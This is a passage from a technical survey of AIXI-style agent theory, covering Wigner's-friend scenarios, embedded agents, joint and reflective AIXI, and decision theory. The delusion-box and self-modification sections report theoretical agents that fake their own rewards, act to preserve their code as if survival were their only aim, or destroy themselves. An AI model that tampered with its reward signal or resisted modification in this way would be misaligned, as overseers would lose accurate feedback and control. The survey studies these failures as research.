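The consistent-histories approach, which Robert Griffiths began in the 1980s, assigns probabilities to whole sequences of events, but only within families whose members do not interfere. Take again the qubit that starts in |0⟩. The amplitude for reaching |0⟩ is 1/2 by way of |+⟩ and 1/2 by way of |−⟩. If nothing records the middle step, the amplitudes add up to 1, which gives a probability of 1. Squaring each amplitude before adding gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Because the two totals differ, under this approach we cannot say that the qubit was in either |+⟩ or |−⟩ on the way.

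The same check applies to Frauchiger and Renner's four agents. The three terms of the joint state contribute amplitudes of 1/√12, −1/√12 and 1/√12 to the result "minus, minus". Squaring their sum gives a probability of 1/12, but their separate squares add to 3/12. So no permitted family contains the results of all four agents, and W₁ may not combine the three inferences. The approach avoids the contradiction by giving up the principle that any two true statements about the past belong in one account.

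### Why everyday records agree

These problems don't arise for people who read the same thermometer because of decoherence, the spread of entanglement from a system to its surroundings. Suppose a photon bounces off the friend's display and leaves in a slightly different state depending on whether the display shows 0 or 1. Let the overlap between the two possible states be 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means perfectly distinguishable. After n such photons, the overlap is 0.99ⁿ, and Wigner's test of the laboratory gives "yes" with probability (1 + 0.99ⁿ)/2. After a thousand photons, this probability is 50.002%, practically the same as the 50% expected if the friend's measurement had simply produced one result or the other. To detect the superposition, Wigner would have to recapture nearly all of the photons.

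The escaping light also carries many copies of the record. The joint state now has one term in which the friend, the display and the light all correspond to 0, and another in which they all correspond to 1. Because they agree in both terms, anyone who reads the display or collects enough of the light will report the same result as the friend. Kolmogorov's condition also holds again, because checking a record that has already spread, and ignoring the result, does not change what anyone can observe later.

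Decoherence explains why the choice of interpretation makes no difference in ordinary laboratories, but not why there is only one result. Both terms remain, and Bong and colleagues stress that getting from them to the single result that people perceive requires an interpretation or an addition to the theory.

### One true environment or several

Suppose the friend is an approximation of AIXI running on an isolated quantum computer. Its measurement adds a 0 or a 1 to its history, which is definite for this agent, and it updates its beliefs as usual. No later percept will contradict this record. If Alice asks for the result, the answer she gets will match it. If she undoes the measurement, she also erases the record. That is a problem for an agent that needs a permanent memory, but it doesn't create a contradiction within the agent's history. Similarly, F₁ never gets to compare an intact memory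 of tails with a "minus" from W₂.

The optimality proofs require more, because they take averages under one true environment μ. Charlie's μ assigns equal probability to his receiving a 0 or a 1. Alice's μ assigns probabilities to her own answers and, if Bob reports to her, to Bob's answers as well. Both environments are computable, so AIXI's mixture contains both. It is less clear that they are parts of a single rule for everybody's percepts.

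For the game with Charlie, such a rule does exist. A program can toss a fair coin for Charlie's result c. If Alice asks him, the program sets her answer to c and draws Bob's from the quantum probabilities given that answer. If she undoes Charlie's measurement, the program ignores c and draws both answers from the quantum probabilities for her plus/minus measurement. The program reproduces all the quantum predictions, and no percept depends on a later action. It violates locality, because the correlation between c and Bob's answer depends on Alice's question, but AIXI's definition doesn't require locality.

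So the Local Friendliness theorem does not rule out one true μ for all observers. Someone who accepts influences like those in Bohmian mechanics can keep it. If someone gives up absoluteness instead, the program's value of c corresponds to no absolute fact in the rounds where Alice erases it. Relational and QBist views then give each agent its own μ. On the many-worlds view, the probabilities in μ are branch weights, and convergence "with probability one" means convergence in branches whose total weight is one.

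If observed events are not absolute, claims about a single agent are little affected, because its predictions and the value of its policy concern only its own percepts. Claims about several agents are more vulnerable. For example, the claim that two AIXI-like agents in the same environment will come to make the same predictions assumes a single distribution over both of their histories. This assumption is safe for two robots in a warehouse, because their records have already spread into their surroundings, but not for a program on an isolated quantum computer and the operator who can run it backwards.

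## What if the environment can change the agent's inputs, memory or code?

AIXI's definition doesn't allow any part of the environment to erase the agent's memory. An operator can do this to a program on a quantum computer by running it backwards, and it could happen to an ordinary robot too, because a robot's memory is a physical part of the world. In papers from 2011 and 2012, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied AIXI-like agents without this protection. They first gave the environment access to the agents' inputs, then to their memory and code, and finally had the environment run the agents.

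### Inputs and the delusion box

A robot that can reach its own camera can tape a photograph over the lens. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), represent this kind of interference with a "delusion box" placed between the agent and the rest of the world, the "inner environment". In each cycle the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program d. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation o, and the box applies d to it, so the agent receives d(o). Initially, d leaves observations unchanged. The paper compares four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things.

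| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box | Behaviour if the environment can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (such as AIXI) | The rewards in its percepts | Sets every reward to 1 | Acts as if survival were its only aim |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, where observations define the goal | Fakes the observations | May look for a safe place before using the box |
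| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Makes its inputs predictable | Has to weigh predictable inputs against information about dangers |
| Knowledge-seeking | The total weight of the environments it rules out | Does not use it consistently | Protects its code but keeps investigating |

Let P be the probability that the reward-seeking agent assigns to a box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if a box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), because the reward in a world without a box is at most 1. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values of P. For r = 1/2, this threshold is 2/3.

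The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Its utility for reaching the goal halves with every cycle of delay. If the real task takes 20 actions but a series of 5 observations satisfies the definition of the goal, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(5−20), or about 1 in 33,000.

A prediction-seeking agent makes roughly log₂(1/w) errors before it learns an environment of weight w. The environments with a box have more total weight than the true environment, so the agent learns that there is a box before it learns how the inner environment works. It then programs the box to produce a simple sequence and makes no more errors. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from that sequence, because inputs it wrote itself don't rule out any of the inner environments it is considering.

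Ring and Orseau argue for these claims without fully proving them, and they assume the agent has explored enough to suspect that a box exists. They also note that the reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the real environment.

The delusion box is consistent with AIXI's definition, because the box and the inner environment together form one computable environment, and AIXI gets the highest possible reward in it. This outcome fails the designers, who wanted the reward to depend on something in the inner environment.

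### Memory that may be false

AIXI's definition requires a complete and correct record of the agent's history. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) drops this requirement. In the paper's model, the environment outputs the agent's entire next memory in each cycle. That memory may be the true history with one more cycle added, or something else.

A deterministic agent can detect some forgeries by working out what it would have done at every point in the recorded history. If the record shows any other action, it must be false. But the environment can avoid detection by letting the agent run for ten cycles, deleting the last five and changing the final observation that remains. The recorded actions still match what the agent would have chosen, because each depended only on what came before it. The environment can repeat this indefinitely.

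A reliable clock would reveal that the record is too short. Orseau and Ring argue that even with a clock, the environment can deceive reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents any number of times. In some environments these agents eventually become predictable, and an environment that can predict their actions can put the right ones in a false record. The knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable, so Orseau and Ring expect the environment to deceive it only finitely often. They admit that this argument has a gap, because some simple transformation of a true record might produce a consistent false one without predicting the agent's actions. Encrypting the record would help only in environments that let the agent write to its own memory.

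They also prove that a deterministic agent can do far worse than one that acts at random. Their proof uses an environment that we can follow with two actions, 0 and 1, and two memories, "blank", which comes with a reward of 0, and "win", which comes with a reward of 1:

1. In cycles 1 and 2 the environment returns "blank", whatever the agent does, and stores the action from cycle 2.
2. From cycle 3 onwards it returns "blank" if the agent repeats the stored action and "win" if the agent takes the other one.

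A deterministic agent always responds to "blank" with the same action, say 1. It takes action 1 in cycle 2, and the environment stores it. In cycle 3 its memory is "blank" again, so it takes action 1 again and gets "blank" again. This continues forever, with no reward. An agent that tosses a fair coin avoids the stored action half the time and averages 1/2. With n actions, a uniformly random agent would average 1 − 1/n. (The paper gives 1/n, which is correct only for n = 2.)

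An agent can do better than flipping a fair coin if it responds to "blank" with action 1 nine times out of ten and always responds to "win" with action 0. With probability 9/10 the stored action is 1. In that case the agent eventually takes action 0 after a "blank" and wins every cycle from then on. If the stored action is 0, it wins 9/19 of the cycles in the long run. Its expected long-run average is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 9/19, or about 0.95. The more rarely the agent responds to "blank" with 0, the closer this average gets to 1, but an agent that never does so gets nothing. So a small amount of randomness is enough to do well here, but no policy has the highest long-run average.

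With an accurate record, AIXI would find that action 1 failed in cycle 3, try action 0 and win from then on. It wouldn't need to act randomly, because its history grows in every cycle and so it never faces the same history twice.

An agent can also take into account that its memory may be false. It then doesn't know how many cycles have passed, so it has to estimate how likely each environment was to produce its present memory m at some unknown time. If we ignore actions at first, Orseau and Ring's probability of m in a deterministic environment q is

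(sum of γₜ over all cycles t in which q produces m) / (sum of all γₜ),

where γₜ is a weight that shrinks over time, because equal weights for infinitely many cycles would have no finite total. An environment that always produces m gives it probability 1. One that goes through all possible memories without repetition gives it only the share of the single cycle in which m appears.

Choosing an action is circular because the best action depends on what the agent probably did before, which depends on how it would choose in each memory state it may have had. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by treating all earlier action sequences of the same length as equally likely. They suspect there is no perfect or canonical way to assign these probabilities.

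### Code that can change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) begins with the example of an agent with arms and fingers, which could reach the computer it runs on. Ring and Orseau extend their delusion-box model to cover changes to the agent's code. The agent's output now also contains a program for its next version, and the environment returns the program c that will actually run, which may be different. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the agent's program.

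AIXI's formula assumes a maximising successor in every future cycle. The new formula takes the maximum only over the present action. Leaving out the discount, the value of action a after history h is

Σ ρ(o, c | h, a) · [u(h′) + value of action c(h′) after h′].

The sum runs over all observations o and next programs c. The letter ρ stands for the agent's beliefs, h′ for the history with the new cycle added, and u for its utility. After this cycle, the formula uses whatever action c would choose, good or bad.

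An agent that plans in this way may decide to give up its intelligence. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that is offered more reward than it could get by any other means if it turns itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. Suppose the agent has ten cycles left and expects a reward of 1/2 in each, for a total of 5. As a simpleton it would get 1 in each, for a total of 10. If a false offer would leave it with nothing, it should accept whenever it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine. A maximiser has no reason to value its ability to choose beyond the reward that ability brings. But if it accepts a false offer, it can no longer correct the mistake.

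With a delusion box, a reward-seeking agent can give itself the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the environment may replace this agent with a simpleton that sets all its inputs to zero. The reward is then 1 while the original program is running and 0 otherwise. The agent's only remaining goal is to preserve its code, so its best policy is the same as the best policy for survival. The argument assumes that this simpleton is the only possible replacement and that the agent can fake its reward without losing sight of real dangers. Ring and Orseau expect similar behaviour under other reasonable circumstances.

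A survival agent may also stop learning. If it comes to believe that action 0 deletes its program for one cycle, it may never try that action again, and so never discover that the action has become harmless. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it must still keep finding things it could not predict. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best suited of the four for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports the claim that this agent would do what its utility function specifies, but not that designers should want a machine that values knowledge above everything else.

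Connecting an ordinary AIXI approximation to its own code doesn't produce an agent of this kind. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* argues that if AIXItl's output is linked to its source code, the result is no longer AIXItl. A commenter replied that it would still be AIXItl in the first cycle. It would then act on the false assumption that its output cannot change its code, and would very probably replace itself with something useless. The commenter is right about the first cycle, because the formula used to choose the first change still assumes a maximising successor.

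### The anvil problem

In a standard example from AIXI's critics, an AIXI-like robot might drop an anvil on its own computer because it has no hypothesis in which its computation stops.

One candidate environment simulates the robot's surroundings in physical detail. The agent's actions enter this simulation from outside, as commands to the robot's motors. If the anvil would also crush the camera and the source of reward, the simulation predicts darkness and no more reward, so the agent avoids the anvil. But if the anvil would hit only the computer, the simulated camera and motors keep working, and the formula keeps choosing the best commands for them. The agent therefore expects to lose nothing, even though the real robot would never move again.

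AIXI's class also contains an environment in which the motors ignore all commands once the computer is damaged. This candidate correctly predicts the consequences of the accident, although it represents the broken computer as broken motors. Before the accident, it makes the same predictions as the first candidate, so experience cannot shift weight from one to the other. Watching other robots break doesn't help, because both candidates simulate those robots in the same way. After the accident, there is no agent left to update its beliefs. AIXI's caution therefore depends on the initial weights, and the more realistic candidate needs extra instructions to link the commands to this particular computer.

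### Death as missing probability

AIXI considers environments that may stop sending percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, treats the shortfall as the chance of death because the agent's policy assigns actions only to histories that end in a percept, and without another percept the agent never acts again.

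The paper proves that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying in this sense has the same value as entering a state where every reward is 0 forever. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and futures that don't occur add nothing to it. So death has a value of 0, even though nobody chose that number.

As a result, adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's behaviour. The constant would add the same amount to every policy's value if all lives were equally long, but an agent that dies early collects it fewer times. Death is the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. The paper proves that an agent that knows the true environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

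Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on value under ignorance, describe a "perilous" environment. Action 1 brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the environment permanently stops sending inputs before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^−t, and the weights add up to 1. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth the sum of 2 · 2^−t · 2^−t over all cycles, which is 2/3, so the safe policy is better. Subtracting 1 from both rewards lowers the safe policy's value to 0 and the dangerous policy's value to 1/3, so the dangerous policy becomes better.

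Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance instead. A candidate that stops predicting then leaves open what comes next, rather than implying that life ends. This gives the agent a set of probability distributions, one for every way to distribute the missing probability among possible futures, and the agent needs a rule for choosing actions based on such a set. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value that, in this setting, equals the lowest expected value over the set. In effect, the agent assumes that the missing probability belongs to the worst possible future.

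The lowest reward in the perilous environment is 1, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The silence begins in cycle t with probability 2^−t, and the weights from that cycle onwards add up to 2^−(t−1). Summing the products of these two quantities over all t gives another 2/3, which raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always 1 | Always 2, with missing probability as death | Always 2, with missing probability as ignorance |
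|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

Under the ignorance reading, the difference between the two policies stays at 1/3 in every row. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the ranking, because every distribution in the set covers complete, infinite histories, and each history gains the same amount. The two readings agree in the second row, where the lowest reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they agree for any finite set of non-negative rewards that includes 0, which covers the usual version of AIXI.

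The ignorance reading removes an arbitrary dependence on the zero point of the reward scale, but it may make the agent reckless. In the first row the agent always chooses action 2, and if silence does mean death, it gets 2/3 when it could have got 1. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they also grant that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Their proposal has a technical advantage because, for suitable utility functions, programs can approximate the value of a policy from below. On the death reading this generally fails if some rewards are negative.

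Neither reading solves the anvil problem. A program can stop producing percepts because of an endless loop unrelated to danger. A program that simulates falling anvils also keeps producing percepts unless it contains an instruction to stop. Finally, missing percepts cannot represent damage that leaves the agent running with altered code.

The death reading also raises a problem about learning. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows that an agent becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two environments, one of which kills it with probability 1/2 in every cycle while the other is safe but otherwise identical. The risky environment gives each percept half the probability that the safe one does. If the agent survives ten cycles, its belief in the risky environment falls to 1/1025, even if that environment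 is the true one. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. But if the danger comes from a single action, such as jumping off a cliff, an agent that never jumps may go on believing that the jump would kill it.

The paper also suggests a use for negative rewards. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, which might stop it from becoming dangerous through self-improvement. But the paper acknowledges that an agent trying to destroy itself may also harm others.

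### An agent that the environment computes

In the models with rewritable code, a computer outside the environment still runs the agent. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this last separation in three steps.

They begin with a policy πₜ that the environment can rewrite:

V(πₜ, h) = Σ(aₜ) πₜ(aₜ | oₜ₋₁) Σ(oₜ) ρ(oₜ | h, aₜ) · [γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)].

The brackets after each Σ work as in AIXI's formula. The agent's output aₜ includes a proposed next policy, and the environment's output oₜ includes the actual one, πₜ₊₁. The new history is h′, and γₜ discounts its utility. The formula has no "max" because it only evaluates a given agent. The best agent is the initial policy π₁ with the highest value.

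In this model, the environment can treat an agent differently because of its code. For every reward-seeking agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments.

The second step drops the separate actions and observations. The environment can read whatever the agent has written in its part of memory, and can write any information for the agent directly into πₜ₊₁. In the third step, the environment also does the agent's computing, which merges the two sums into one:

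V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The best agent is now the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value V(π₁), where l is the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how fast the agent runs. If a program computes for too long, the world changes before it acts. Under Stuart Russell's earlier idea of bounded optimality, the best agent is the best program for a given machine, but that machine is outside the environment.

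The only genuine choice in this theory is the programmers' selection of π₁, and Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are part of the environment too. The theory also doesn't require the agent to model itself, because it ranks programs by their results, whether or not they can predict a world that contains them.

Orseau and Ring's main illustration is a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. The initial program fills a small square of cells, and the cells around it can be in any state. The square contains a pattern called the agent's heart, and the utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program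 is the one whose heart survives longest on average. If the square is large enough, the best program may have to learn about its surroundings and react to approaching gliders, for example by moving the heart out of their way.

The agent has no fixed boundary after the first step. Its heart may drift out of the original square, and πₜ is then just the part of the grid that the utility function examines, which could be the whole grid. The agent doesn't have to represent survival as a goal internally. The utility drops to 0 when the heart is gone, so the agent's death doesn't need a separate definition in terms of missing percepts. Orseau and Ring don't specify what makes the later pattern the same agent as the earlier one.

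Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness failures, grant that this model seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes too few assumptions. The Game of Life supports their objection. A block of four live cells never changes if the cells around it are dead. If the heart is such a block and the surroundings are almost certainly empty, the block alone has nearly the highest possible value, though it does nothing. With many gliders around, the best program might be extremely complicated. The equation covers both cases, but nothing about intelligence follows from it until somebody specifies the environment ρ and the utility u.

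Giving ρ the universal weights of AIXI's mixture would not restore AIXI's theorems, because they describe an agent that keeps an accurate record and revises its beliefs as percepts arrive. In the final equation, ρ represents the beliefs of whoever selects the program. The program need not have beliefs or a record, so it may have nothing that converges to the truth. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know too little about ρ and that their equation makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions.

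The objection is weaker if we read the equation as a definition of what programmers are trying to achieve. If a machine's surroundings can alter or destroy it, the quality of its program depends on the hardware and on what is likely to happen to the machine. The equation includes this dependence, which AIXI's definition leaves out. But a theory of how such machines learn needs further assumptions about the world. One possibility, mentioned by Orseau and Ring, is that our universe allows intelligent patterns to last for a long time, partly because skulls protect them. A skull keeps most outside influences away from the brain, so an agent inside one may be close enough to AIXI's separate agent for some of the theorems to hold approximately. Nobody has yet shown how much protection this would take.

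## Can an agent predict a world that contains itself?

Even if the world could not alter AIXI, AIXI would still have trouble predicting a world that contains another AIXI. The theorems about learning assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's candidates. AIXI's candidates are all lower semicomputable, but AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any lower semicomputable environment, so no candidate can reproduce the other AIXI's choices.

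This causes no problem as long as AIXI affects the world only through its actions. When it plays chess against an ordinary program, its candidates receive its moves as inputs and never have to predict them. The difficulty arises when a percept depends on another computation of AIXI's kind, for example when the opponent is a second AIXI or a screen shows what an AIXI would do in some other situation. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, as Meulemans and colleagues note, so AIXI may still predict well but has no guarantee of doing so.

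### How far AIXI is from being computable

Theorists sort functions into levels by how hard they are to compute. At level 1, an ordinary program can compute the function to any precision. Level 2 adds the limit-computable functions, for which a program produces guesses that converge to the right value without showing how close they are. A program could compute these functions to any precision if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program ever stops. Level 3 functions need an oracle that reveals whether programs with a halting oracle ever stop, and so on. Lower semicomputable functions lie between levels 1 and 2.

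*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that the following levels are high enough:

| Agent | To find the best action | To find an action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that knows the true environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with discounting, step-by-step definition | 3 | 2 |

The original definition with discounting calculates values conditional on the agent surviving forever. The step-by-step definition drops this condition, which lowers both entries by one level. The paper concludes that AIXI is not limit computable, but its lower bounds prove this only for the original definition with discounting.

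Ties between actions explain much of the difference between the two columns. Suppose two actions have exactly equal value, and a program approximates both values more and more closely. Tiny errors may put first one action ahead and then the other, so the program may switch between them forever. If an action within ε of the best is good enough, the program can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by at least ε/2. It then switches only finitely often, because the approximations converge.

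AIXI is outside its own class even if we let it take slightly worse actions, because the near-best version is not lower semicomputable either. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't work, because the class has to contain the agents that result from using it, and adding a candidate can change those agents. Meulemans and colleagues describe two agents that each have a list of possible policies for the other. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy changes the first agent's best policy in turn. Giving every candidate a halting oracle doesn't help, because planning with the stronger candidates is harder still, and the resulting agent is again outside the class.

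### An agent that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let it predict its own actions in the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness failures, call this agent joint AIXI. Its candidates are lower semicomputable semimeasures over the whole history, so each one assigns probabilities to actions as well as percepts:

ξ_U(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ).

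Joint AIXI evaluates an action by using ξ_U to predict the percepts that would follow, and it plans with these predictions as AIXI does with its mixture ξ. But it chooses actions to maximise reward rather than drawing them from ξ_U, which again takes it outside its class. Since this leaves few useful guarantees about the actions, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose them and study the worst case.

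The test environment is about as simple as possible. Each action is 0 or 1, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action. AIXI learns this copying environment quickly. If the environment's weight in the mixture ξ is 1/1024, then ξ gives the correct rewards for any series of actions a probability of at least 1/1024. Each time AIXI gives the correct reward a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the series at least halves, so this can happen at most ten times.

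Joint AIXI has no such limit. A 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that, for some series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. The probability of the whole series of rewards then goes to zero. No program can generate these actions, because a program could then also generate the complete history, and the universal distribution would learn to predict it.

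Another theorem from the same work shows that Solomonoff normalisation, which corrects for missing probability, fixes this problem. The normalised probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary picks the actions.

Together, the two theorems show that joint AIXI's lasting error in the copying environment is missing probability. Normalisation doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong reward, so the wrong reward's share must go to zero even without it. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI keeps expecting to die.

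Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. Its own policy might never produce the adversary's actions. If it settled on action 1 in the copying environment, its history would from then on be all ones, which the universal distribution learns to predict. But it would have a reason to settle on action 1 only if it had already learned something about the rewards, so this argument can't show that it learns. The normalised version predicts correctly for whatever actions it takes, but it might always take action 0, correctly predict no reward, and never find out what action 1 brings. Wyeth and Hutter also think the positive result is unlikely to extend to stochastic environments, but they leave the question open.

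### When an action counts as evidence

Joint AIXI also differs from AIXI in how it uses its actions. A candidate that gave the action a high probability gains weight when the agent takes that action:

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(aₜ | h) / ξ_U(aₜ | h).

Joint AIXI makes the same adjustment for actions it is only considering, so its beliefs about the world differ from one option to the next. This follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and doesn't treat the choice as evidence about anything the action cannot influence. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Hutter extended both theories to agents that act many times in *Sequential extensions of causal and evidential decision theory* (2015). In the causal version, only percepts change the weights.

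The difference matters when other agents resemble the one that is choosing. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 0.6, and if both defect, each gets 0.2. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. One copy considers three hypotheses about the pair. Meulemans and colleagues would call these hypotheses universes, because each covers the agent as well as its surroundings.

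| Hypothesis | Initial weight | Weight given "I cooperate" | Weight given "I defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies cooperate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both copies defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each copy tosses a coin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *Probability that the other copy cooperates* | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An evidential agent expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from cooperating and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates. A causal agent uses the initial weights for both options. It expects 0.3 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so it defects.

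Causal decision theorists point out that the choice has no effect on the other copy, and that defecting brings more whatever the other copy does. Evidential decision theorists can reply that two copies that accept this argument get 0.2 each, while two that reject it get 0.6 each. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theory because it opens new ways to cooperate and because it suits present-day AI models, which predict the next item from those before it and don't easily represent interventions. That fit makes such agents easier to build, but has no bearing on which choice is rational.

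For AIXI, the two theories agree because its prior makes the agent's policy independent of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that a joint distribution with such a prior yields AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor. A universal prior over whole universes doesn't keep policy and environment independent. A universe whose two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one whose agents run unrelated programs, so the prior gives it more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

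Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise between the two theories. They turn each joint candidate into an environment by keeping only its predictions for percepts, and they update the weights only on percepts. A single candidate can still connect the agent's actions with another agent's behaviour, but the agent's actions no longer raise the weights of the candidates that predicted them. The new mixture gives every series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it. An agent using it therefore cannot fail in the copying environment as joint AIXI can.

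### A machine that does the opposite

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions with a distribution that doesn't produce them. To fix this, the agent needs a way to predict itself and other machines as powerful as it is. An old difficulty for any such method is that a machine could look up the prediction of its own behaviour and do the opposite.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with this. A reflective oracle answers whether a machine T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. T may consult the same oracle, whereas a halting oracle covers only machines that don't use it.

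*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a contrary machine. The machine queries the oracle on whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1.
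- If q is greater than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. The machine still does the opposite of every answer it gets, but no answer is false, because its probability of outputting 1 is neither above nor below 1/2. The same works for other thresholds: if the machine asks about 1/3, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 2/3, and the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/3.

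Some machines may also run forever without any output. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and never finishes in the remaining cases. The oracle may then treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. This turns every semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that approaches one in the limit. The search goes through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it writes down approximate answers to the first k questions, as multiples of 2^−k. It then runs the machines in those questions for k steps, using the written answers whenever a machine consults the oracle, and checks for contradictions. If there are none, it moves on to stage k + 1 and refines the answers. If no refinement works, it goes back and changes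 an earlier answer. A reflective oracle exists, so some path through this search never fails. Each stage also has only finitely many possible sets of answers, so the search eventually stops revising any given answer, although nobody can tell when.

A reflective oracle is therefore limit computable, but it cannot solve the halting problem. If a machine could use the oracle to decide which programs halt, it could calculate the oracle's answer about the machine itself and do the opposite without any randomness, which would bring back the contradiction.

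### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose candidate environments are all those that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. Leike and colleagues prove that this class contains the agent's own mixture and that, for every environment in the class, a machine with the oracle can compute a best policy. A world that contains other agents of this kind is therefore in the class, so realizability holds.

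The second proof avoids the difficulty with ties because the agent doesn't need to detect them. To compare two actions with values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then equally good.

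Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so programs can approximate this agent in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown this for AIXI itself, and they call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents. They consider it seriously limited, however, because it still models an agent with unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how it would treat self-improvement. Reflective AIXI would gain nothing from a faster processor, though a robot may gain a lot.

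With the oracle, all the candidates are proper probability distributions, so none of them predicts that percepts will stop. This removes the missing probability that could be interpreted as death in AIXI. A designer who wants the agent to consider its own end has to represent it some other way, such as an endless series of zero rewards.

### Players who learn about each other

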